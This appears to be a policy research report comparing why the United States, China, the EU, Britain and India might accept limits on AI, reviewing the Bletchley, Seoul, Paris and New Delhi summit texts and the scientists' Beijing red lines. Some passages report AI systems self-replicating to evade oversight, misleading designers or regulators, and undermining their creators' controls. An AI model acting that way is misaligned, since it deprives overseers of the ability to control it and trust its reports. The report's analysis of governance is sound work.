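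Shortly before the September talks, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The first was to separate a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". The second was for the United States to show that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through outside audits. Both conditions suggest that Chinese officials suspect that safety rules are another way to hold China back.

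The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, suggests a reason for fear that Beijing has not given, which is that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It also suggests that the party probably thinks a hurried American laboratory is more likely than a Chinese company to build such an AI. The think tank is guessing, but its account is plausible and would give China a strong interest in limits on American laboratories.

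### Europe, Britain and the developing countries

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that prioritizes protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing. It places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities could cause harm across the Union. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

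Loss of control came into European law through these rules on systemic risk. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping a model aligned with human intent. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act is the most comprehensive AI law among these five parties, but it does not apply to AI that states use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses that rival powers worry about most.

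Britain has moved in the American direction. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The government's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute does study loss of control. Britain has no general AI law and relies mostly on the institute's testing and on existing regulators.

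India mainly fears missing the benefits of AI. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint" and propose no new AI law for now. They list loss of control as a risk alongside malicious use and discrimination. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 also focuses mainly on development, and it raises concerns about dependence on foreign technology and about systems trained on data that represents Africans poorly. Such governments could see an international limit on AI as a way for countries that already have the technology to keep it to themselves.

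### Where the reasons meet

The last column of the table below compares the reasons in each row. "Coincide" means governments fear roughly the same thing. "Same rule" means their reasons differ but could support the same rule, and "opposite rules" means their reasons lead them to want incompatible things.

| | United States | China | European Union | Britain | India | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
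| Main danger | China taking the lead; cyberattack and theft | Exclusion from the technology; disorder at home | Harm to health, safety and rights | Attacks and serious crime using AI | Missing the benefits | Opposite rules on access |
| Preferred remedy | Faster innovation, voluntary testing | Compulsory registration at home, UN-led rules abroad | Binding law | Testing by a state institute | Voluntary guidelines, existing law | Same rule on testing, opposite on compulsion |
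| Loss of control | Absent from the June 2026 order; appears in later speeches | Named repeatedly, in several senses | Named as a systemic risk | Named and studied | Named in a list | Same rule |
| Misuse by non-state groups | High priority | Named | Part of systemic risk | Highest priority | Named | Coincide |
| Military use | Faster adoption | Asks major powers for prudence | Outside the AI Act | Accepts it with human involvement | Thinks a treaty on autonomous weapons premature | Mostly opposite rules |
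| State security | Protect systems, deny technology to rivals | Includes political stability and control of information | Left to member states | Central to the institute's work | Named as a risk | Opposite rules |

Governments' reasons are closest on misuse by non-state groups. No government wants terrorists to have expert help with a pathogen. Before the September talks, Bessent's agenda reportedly included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which matches the 2023 Chinese initiative almost exactly.

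Yet governments that share a fear may still disagree on a rule to address it. Much of China's AI strategy depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A strict rule to keep strangers from obtaining powerful models would burden China more than the United States, whose leading laboratories mostly keep their models on their own servers.

Governments may want human control of AI for different reasons. An American official may want it so that commanders keep their authority, a Chinese official so that AI does not disturb public order, and a European regulator because people have a right to a human decision. All three could sign a rule that no AI system may copy itself to outside computers without permission. But a general promise to keep AI "controllable" would mean different things to each of them. A Chinese regulator might see a chatbot that freely criticised the Communist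 Party as out of control, while an American would call the same behaviour free speech.

Governments disagree most clearly about access to the technology. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to stay ahead, and China sees those restrictions as the problem. Leaving the reasons out of an agreement would not help, because the two governments want opposite things. They would also disagree about a freeze on further progress, because it would lock in whatever lead the United States had when the freeze began. That outcome would be consistent with Bessent's stated reason but not with China's.

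### A closer comparison of American and Chinese documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two countries more systematically. It draws on 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing them. Two members of the team then judged whether the countries' views on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

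The two sides agreed at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. They agreed strongly about unreliable systems and about users knowing too little about the AI they use, and moderately about bias, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. They agreed less on remedies. Agreement was strong on using AI itself to improve safety and on consulting a wide range of experts and companies, moderate on testing, licensing and outside audits, and weak on risk assessments, disclosure and legal liability.

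Siddiqui and colleagues found more agreement about what might go wrong than about what to do. This fits poorly with the theory of incompletely theorized agreements, which would lead one to expect shared rules and divided reasons. The mismatch is perhaps partly because their risk categories are broad, and it is easy to agree that AI should be "reliable". The remedies they compared were also mostly domestic, so they reflect each country's legal system and may be weak evidence of the limits it would accept abroad.

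The evidence on chemical weapons fits the theory better. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was whether a model makes such weapons easier to build than the internet alone does. The CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals as part of "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. The American officials worried about what a user could build and the Chinese testers about what a model might say, but both would want a model to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas.

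The two approaches would give different results in harder cases. A model might help a chemist through a series of innocent-looking laboratory steps that add up to a weapon. An American evaluator would look for that, but a test for forbidden content might miss it because no single answer breaks a rule. A model that repeated textbook facts about a toxic chemical could fail the content test and pass the American one. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries' evaluations were becoming more alike, and that Chinese companies knew about the American tests.

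The study has weaknesses as evidence of what governments fear. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Sixteen of the 44 documents came from companies. The team settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often its members coded a passage the same way. Repeating the study with the Action Plan and the June 2026 order in place of Biden's would probably show less overlap on bias, and perhaps more on cybersecurity.

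### What the public thinks

Public opinion on AI differs more between countries than the official documents do. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries for its *AI Monitor* in 2024. In China, 83 percent thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States, even though China regulates AI more heavily. Ipsos polls online, and in several developing countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

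People with different hopes for AI can still want rules. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. But "regulation" is too vague to show that they agreed on a specific rule, and they might well have disagreed about any particular law.

People also disagree about who should write limits on AI. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, not including China. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. A limit drafted by the United States and China together might therefore need other backers to win public trust elsewhere.

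Surveys of experts are less helpful, because few compare countries. One exception is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected this within about 74. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the result at least counts against the idea that only Western researchers take such systems seriously. None of these surveys included the officials who would negotiate a treaty.

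### How far to trust official words

Officials adapt their words to the audience. In September, at an event hosted by the right-wing news site Breitbart, Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). About a week later he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). In November he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York about "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These statements don't contradict each other, but a Chinese official who read only one would badly misjudge American policy.

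Governments may also do what their documents rule out. Trump's June order does not authorise compulsory licensing, yet the Center for American Progress describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for American models in the months around it. The administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt. Anyone who relied on the order alone would have underestimated the American government's willingness to restrict AI.

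Sheehan warns American officials against taking Chinese assurances on trust. A Chinese official's statement that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously" proves little. But Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and put effort into safeguards. Such conversations can test a stated reason in a way that reading documents cannot. They still don't show that the government will act on that reason, and Sheehan expects both governments to decide mainly by national and political self-interest.

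Official statements deserve more weight when they are legally binding. The AI Act creates duties that European regulators can enforce, and an executive order directs American agencies, but a speech commits nobody. A public reason still has some value when it isn't the real one, because a government that accepts a limit has to defend it at home, which is easier if it has already described the danger. Xi's remarks on human control would make it easier for Chinese officials to justify a rule against self-copying AI, whatever Xi privately thinks of the risk.

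The documents are least informative about how much each government cares about the risks it names. A government can mention loss of control in every speech without revealing how much it would slow AI development to prevent it.

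## What the AI summit declarations agreed on

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI and issued a joint declaration at each. The declarations are not treaties, but they show what wording governments with quite different fears were willing to sign, and which of that wording was kept from one summit to the next.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

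The declaration's strongest sentence begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk.

Governments with different fears could sign these sentences because they didn't have to choose between them. The words "deliberate" and "misuse" covered terrorism, while "unintentional" and "control" covered runaway systems. "Human intent" doesn't specify whose intent counts, so an American official could take it to mean the developer's or the user's, while a Chinese official could include the state's. Governments also didn't have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, since "potential" covers any probability above zero.

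Some governments had other priorities. Quartz reported that one of the Biden administration's main concerns was that AI would widen inequality within and between countries. According to the South China Morning Post, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for countries to share AI knowledge and release the technology as open source. The declaration accommodated these priorities because it also covers human rights, development and the digital divide.

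Sunstein advised looking for agreement on particulars, but the governments at Bletchley agreed on a general description of the danger and left the response open. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, wording that almost any amount of activity would satisfy. Their most concrete commitment was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they endorsed working together on testing new models. China was not part of this group, and Britain had not invited the Chinese officials to that day's session on safety and security risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, mistakenly credited all 28 governments with a joint commitment to testing.

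The summit led to a series of international scientific reports, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute afterward. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also describes agreements between the two countries on shared safety standards.

### Seoul and the first named capabilities

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces the two that governments signed. In a general declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and promised to promote "democratic values", a phrase that China would have found hard to accept.

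Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement the next day. China attended but did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, gives no reason for this and mentions only that China took part in the discussions. Brazil and Ireland, which had both joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories.

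The ministers' statement describes the danger more precisely than any other summit text. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission is a plausible red line. The 27 governments, including the American one, identified this behaviour as a possible severe risk but did not forbid it.

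The companies made the firmest promises. AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be "intolerable". In the extreme case, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Zhipu.ai therefore accepted the idea of thresholds, although the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit.

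### Two refusals in Paris

France renamed the next full summit the AI Action Summit and widened its subject. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published lists as signatories 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, open models, jobs and energy. In a short passage on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In that passage, the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

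Their most concrete governance commitment was to start two United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what in the declaration the British government disagreed with.

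The American government gave no formal reasons for not signing the Paris summit declaration, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and, in a passage that DW quotes, against cheap technology from authoritarian states. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and inclusivity.

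The United States apparently tried to change the Paris summit declaration before declining to sign it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two.

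Britain and the United States both refused, but for very different reasons, so their refusal was itself a small incompletely theorized agreement. It was easy to reach because neither government had to do anything afterwards or trust the other to do anything.

### New Delhi

India held the fourth summit in February 2026. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The total had risen to 91 by March, according to the Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the declaration. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the embassy's list.

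The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk" or "safety". Its endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry. They also "take note of" several new platforms and charters, including one on spreading access to AI, which is the closest they came to a concrete step. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

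Governments had settled the wording before their leaders arrived. The Council of the EU circulated a draft dated 10 February, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that differs from the final version mainly in grammar and spelling. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out a day later than expected. The hosts probably used the extra day to collect endorsements rather than to negotiate.

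AI companies made separate voluntary commitments in New Delhi to publish aggregate data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Neither commitment is connected to the thresholds from Seoul.

The table sorts the main commitments from the four summits by how much they settle.

| Summit | Commitment | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on frontier risks | Agreed principle | National safety institutes, scientific reports |
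| Bletchley | Meet again in 2024 | Agreed particular | Governments met in Seoul |
| Seoul (ministers) | Work out when a model's risks become severe | Middle-level rule, with the content left open | No joint thresholds |
| Seoul (companies) | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Agreed particular | Many companies published one |
| Seoul (companies) | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's threshold | Middle-level rule | Each company sets and applies its own threshold |
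| Paris | Start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | Agreed particular | The General Assembly created both |
| New Delhi | Recognise the importance of secure AI | Agreed principle | Nothing that anyone could check |

The specific points governments agreed on in the four texts all concern a meeting, a document or a new body. Governments did not promise in any of the texts that an AI system would never do a certain thing.

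### The thresholds promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, companies and governments made separate promises about risk thresholds, both to be met before the Paris summit. Each company would define the point at which a risk became "intolerable", with advice from its home government where appropriate, and publish it. Governments would work with companies and researchers to identify when risks became "severe". In the British press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, explained that companies would set limits beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

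The ministers planned to collaborate "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so a government that had produced nothing by February 2025 could still say it had kept its word. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that governments would draw red lines, which is much more than the ministers had promised.

A usable threshold needs a capability, a test for it, a result that counts as failure and a consequence for failing. For example, governments could agree on a test in which biology students attempt harmless stand-in tasks for making a pathogen. If students using a model completed the tasks much more often than students using only a search engine, no company could release that model. Governments would have to agree on the tasks and on what "much more often" means, but not on whether terrorism or public disorder was the better reason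 for the rule.

The governments never published joint thresholds of this kind at a summit. The Paris statement mentions the earlier commitments without adding any proposals, and the New Delhi declaration omits the subject. The change of American president in January 2025 can't be the only explanation, because France had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and then left thresholds out of the summit it hosted.

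The companies did more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development or deployment if a company cannot manage the risks. They also call for tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers, fewer than had signed in Seoul. The median score is about 18 percent, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would score 54 percent. The commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word, although the companies had agreed in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

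The Seoul text also allows a company to move its own threshold if it explains the change publicly. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A threshold gives little protection if a company can loosen it when a competitor ignores it, though it is understandable that a company in a race would want that option.

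Some of what the summits agreed on has since entered law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and a 2025 California law both call on large developers to publish frameworks and explain how they judge dangerous capabilities. Developers still set most of the limits on acceptable risk themselves. The AI Act's computing threshold doesn't replace those limits, because it doesn't specify which risks nobody may take.

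### Foundations or evasions

The Carnegie Endowment thought that Bletchley could "lay the foundations for an international AI safety regime". Three years later, there is a reasonable amount of evidence for this view. The British institute still tests models, and the American one continued under a new administration, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul gave legislators something to write into law. Before the summits, a government that wanted to limit a dangerous capability would have had few staff who could measure it.

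This progress happened mostly within countries or among allies. The Seoul summit led to an international network of safety institutes, but China isn't a member. If a limit depended on American and Chinese officials trusting the same test, the summits would have prepared only the American officials.

Critics doubted the value of the texts from the start. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* pointed out that Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, was still appealing for a network of safety institutes after governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The later texts strengthen the critics' case. Governments wrote of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley and "severe" risks in Seoul, then mentioned risk only briefly in Paris and not at all in New Delhi. The number of signatories roughly tripled over the same period, partly because they had less to agree to.

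In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, welcomed the move away from existential threats, although they too considered Paris a missed opportunity. Governments that mainly want access to AI had good reason to prefer the New Delhi text, because from their point of view the first two summits had concentrated on other people's worries.

Ó hÉigeartaigh draws a lesson from Paris, where the official programme had so little room for safety work that companies and experts had to present theirs in hotels around the city. He warned that a summit covering extreme risks, faster development and social harms together would produce a watered-down text at best. He recommends separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, perhaps starting with attacks by criminals and other non-state groups. Governments' reasons for acting are also most alike on that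 issue.

The critics are right that the texts contain no limits on AI, and governments clearly postponed the hard choice about thresholds until most of them had stopped discussing it. But vague wording did not cause the disagreement, which soon became public when two governments refused to sign in Paris. Governments probably could not have agreed on firmer wording anyway. If Britain had insisted on numerical thresholds at Bletchley, the result might have been fewer signatories and no institutes.

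### How much a signature proves

Signing a declaration costs a government very little, so governments that would keep a binding rule and governments that would break it can both be expected to sign. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all governments would keep a binding version of some promise. Of those, 95 percent sign the declaration, and so do 85 percent of the rest. The chance that a signatory would keep the binding rule is

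(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

The signature raises the estimate only from 50 percent to 53 percent. For a government that refuses to sign, the same calculation gives 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.075), or 25 percent, so in this example a refusal is much stronger evidence than a signature.

Real refusals are harder to interpret. If the British government's explanation was sincere, it refused the Paris text because it wanted more on security, which does not suggest that it would break a stricter rule. China's absence from the Seoul statement could reflect an objection to thresholds, to the other signatories, or to a text written largely by others.

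Declarations are useful because they show which descriptions of a danger governments can accept in public, and so which words might survive in the preamble of a treaty. The Seoul statement is good evidence that American, Indian and European ministers could all describe unauthorised self-copying as a severe risk in 2024. We can't infer from it whether any of them would have stopped a profitable company from releasing a model that did this, because signing didn't require them to admit inspectors, withdraw a product or check a rival's compliance.

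A government can also abandon a declaration whenever it wants. The United States signed in Seoul under one president and refused to sign in Paris under the next, without having to give the notice of withdrawal that a treaty would have required.

### The UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold its second in New York in 2027. All member states can take part, which addresses the complaint that a few rich countries write the rules. However, the Dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot adopt binding limits. The title of a Brookings briefing prepared that July, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests that the summer's meetings had not brought the United States and China closer.

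Britain is trying a smaller forum, the G20 group of major economies. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the group to arrange a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November he named the proposal the Manchester Compact and set out its central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

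Britain's AI Security Institute had just briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). The institute, which Britain founded at the time of the Bletchley summit, had therefore helped put loss of control back on the diplomatic agenda after two summits that had barely mentioned it.

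*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve science and medicine but stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first and last are agreed principles, and "control" already means different things in Washington and Beijing. The other two are closer to middle-level rules and could become agreed particulars with some drafting. In the same announcement, Burnham's office describes a British cybersecurity bill that requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Compact so far calls only for developers to be "quick". If it set a deadline and defined an incident, a government could tell when a company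 had missed the deadline.

The Compact has no text or signatories yet. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on these guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported that the American hosts of this year's G20 were hollowing out its agenda, which is a poor start for a British plan that depends on the same forum. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. This weakens Britain's position, because it will be asking other governments to accept safeguards that it has not yet imposed on its own companies.

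The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Any measurable test or reporting deadline in them would go beyond what governments accepted at the four summits.

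## Red lines drawn up by scientists from rival countries

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Chinese and Western scientists met privately in Beijing and wrote a list of five things an AI system should never do. Governments made no promise of this kind at any of the four summits. Nobody at the Beijing meeting could bind a government, but the list gives governments specific prohibitions to accept or reject.

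### How track-two dialogue works

Participants in track-two dialogues are usually former officials, academics and business people who know how their government thinks but do not speak for it. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. Several participants described it in a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, pays for the dialogue. The two teams meet in third countries and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Tsinghua side.

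The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos, and Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. The memos made it harder for people who wanted to rush military AI into service to argue that the rival didn't understand the dangers and would cut corners anyway.

The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios that did not reveal which country had caused an accident, and at in-person meetings she could put Americans and Chinese on the same team. In August 2024 the two sides published a joint glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on it, said that when they discussed "meaningful human control" they wanted to find common wording and also to learn why the two countries defined it differently.

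Other organisers aim for a joint text from each meeting. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing.

Participants then take their ideas to officials, who are free to ignore them. R. David Edelman, a Brookings team member who used to work in government, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Because a government can ignore or disown the results, it can easily let such talks go ahead, but the talks are weak evidence of what it would accept.

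IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* warns that experts at such talks could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or let slip how capable their country's systems are.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are quicker and more public. Four scientists convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The participants recommended defining red lines but did not list any.

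The scientists wrote the list at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that they discussed the risks and agreed on a statement on the first day. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". IDAIS does not name the officials or mention any commitments they made.

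The 24 signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from a leading American AI company. An Anthropic researcher signed the later statements.

### The five Beijing red lines

The wording comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The different fears that could be reasons to support each line are inferred from what governments have said elsewhere.

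The first red line forbids AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". People who fear loss of control have an obvious reason to support it. An American security official might support the ban on copying because a model that spreads to outside computers could end up in a rival's hands. A Chinese regulator might support it because unregistered copies would escape the state's system of registration and testing. The ban on self-improvement is harder to agree on. A government whose main fear is falling behind may want AI to speed up AI research, and would accept this part only if it thought human approval caused little delay.

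Under the second line, no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The Chinese Communist Party could accept this because it tolerates no rival centre of power, and a democratic government could accept it because it does not want software manipulating voters or officials. But this agreed principle would settle little, because "unduly" leaves open almost every case that anyone would argue about.

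The third red line rules out systems that make it much easier for "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or that breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. People can support it because they fear terrorism or, as in China, because instructions for such weapons are treated as forbidden content. But "actors" includes states, so read literally, the line would stop American and Chinese nuclear laboratories from using AI to design warheads, which neither government is likely to accept. A version limited to non-state groups would address the fear of terrorism that governments share.

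The fourth line is that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A finance ministry might support this line to protect banks. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, and colleagues give a different reason: a government might mistake an AI-enabled attack for a deliberate act by its rival and escalate. The difficulty is that the line forbids an ability that armed forces and cyber defenders want. Trump's June 2026 order, for instance, provides for tests of hacking ability but does not forbid that ability.

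The last line protects the other four by requiring that no AI system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross them. A scientist may fear a system that hides its aims, a regulator in Beijing or Brussels may need test results they can trust, and a general may want weapons that behave as they did in trials. Hardly anyone wants to be fooled by their own system, so this is probably the easiest line to support for different reasons.

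The scientists who signed the Beijing list also endorsed a shared reason for its rules. Their statement opens by warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The list therefore doesn't show that people with different fears can agree on red lines, though governments with different fears could try to agree on its rules.

The list's enforcement plan would divide governments more than the list itself. The scientists wanted countries to register large training runs, and to admit foreign AI products only if an international audit had found that the producer's country met global standards. A Chinese official could easily see such an audit as another way to shut Chinese companies out. The scientists also asked for broad access to AI's benefits, which answers part of that concern.

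### From a list to institutions

The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, kept the list unchanged and addressed who would enforce it. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, reproduces the Venice statement. Under the plan, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Authorities from different countries would also prepare for emergencies together, partly by sharing incident reports. The scientists asked for research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims.

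In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists concentrated on deception by AI. They now described it as a present danger, writing that "some AI systems today already demonstrate" both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate the standards.

The Shanghai request differs from the Beijing lines in two ways that matter for governments. Three of the five Beijing lines, including those on copying and hacking, forbid a system from being *able* to do something, while the Shanghai request concerns what a system does. A military that keeps a capable hacking model under guard would breach a ban on the ability to hack but not a ban on hacking. By using the word "verifiable", the scientists also commit themselves to lines that an outsider can check, though whether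 anyone can check the existing five is a difficult question.

The organisers planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026 but do not appear to have published a statement from one.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both IDAIS regulars, as well as the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. Former heads of state also signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces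 the chemical weapons ban.

The letter does not specify the red lines. The campaign offered examples, including lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that copy themselves and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. Other candidates included mass surveillance, social scoring, the design of biological weapons and AI that impersonates people.

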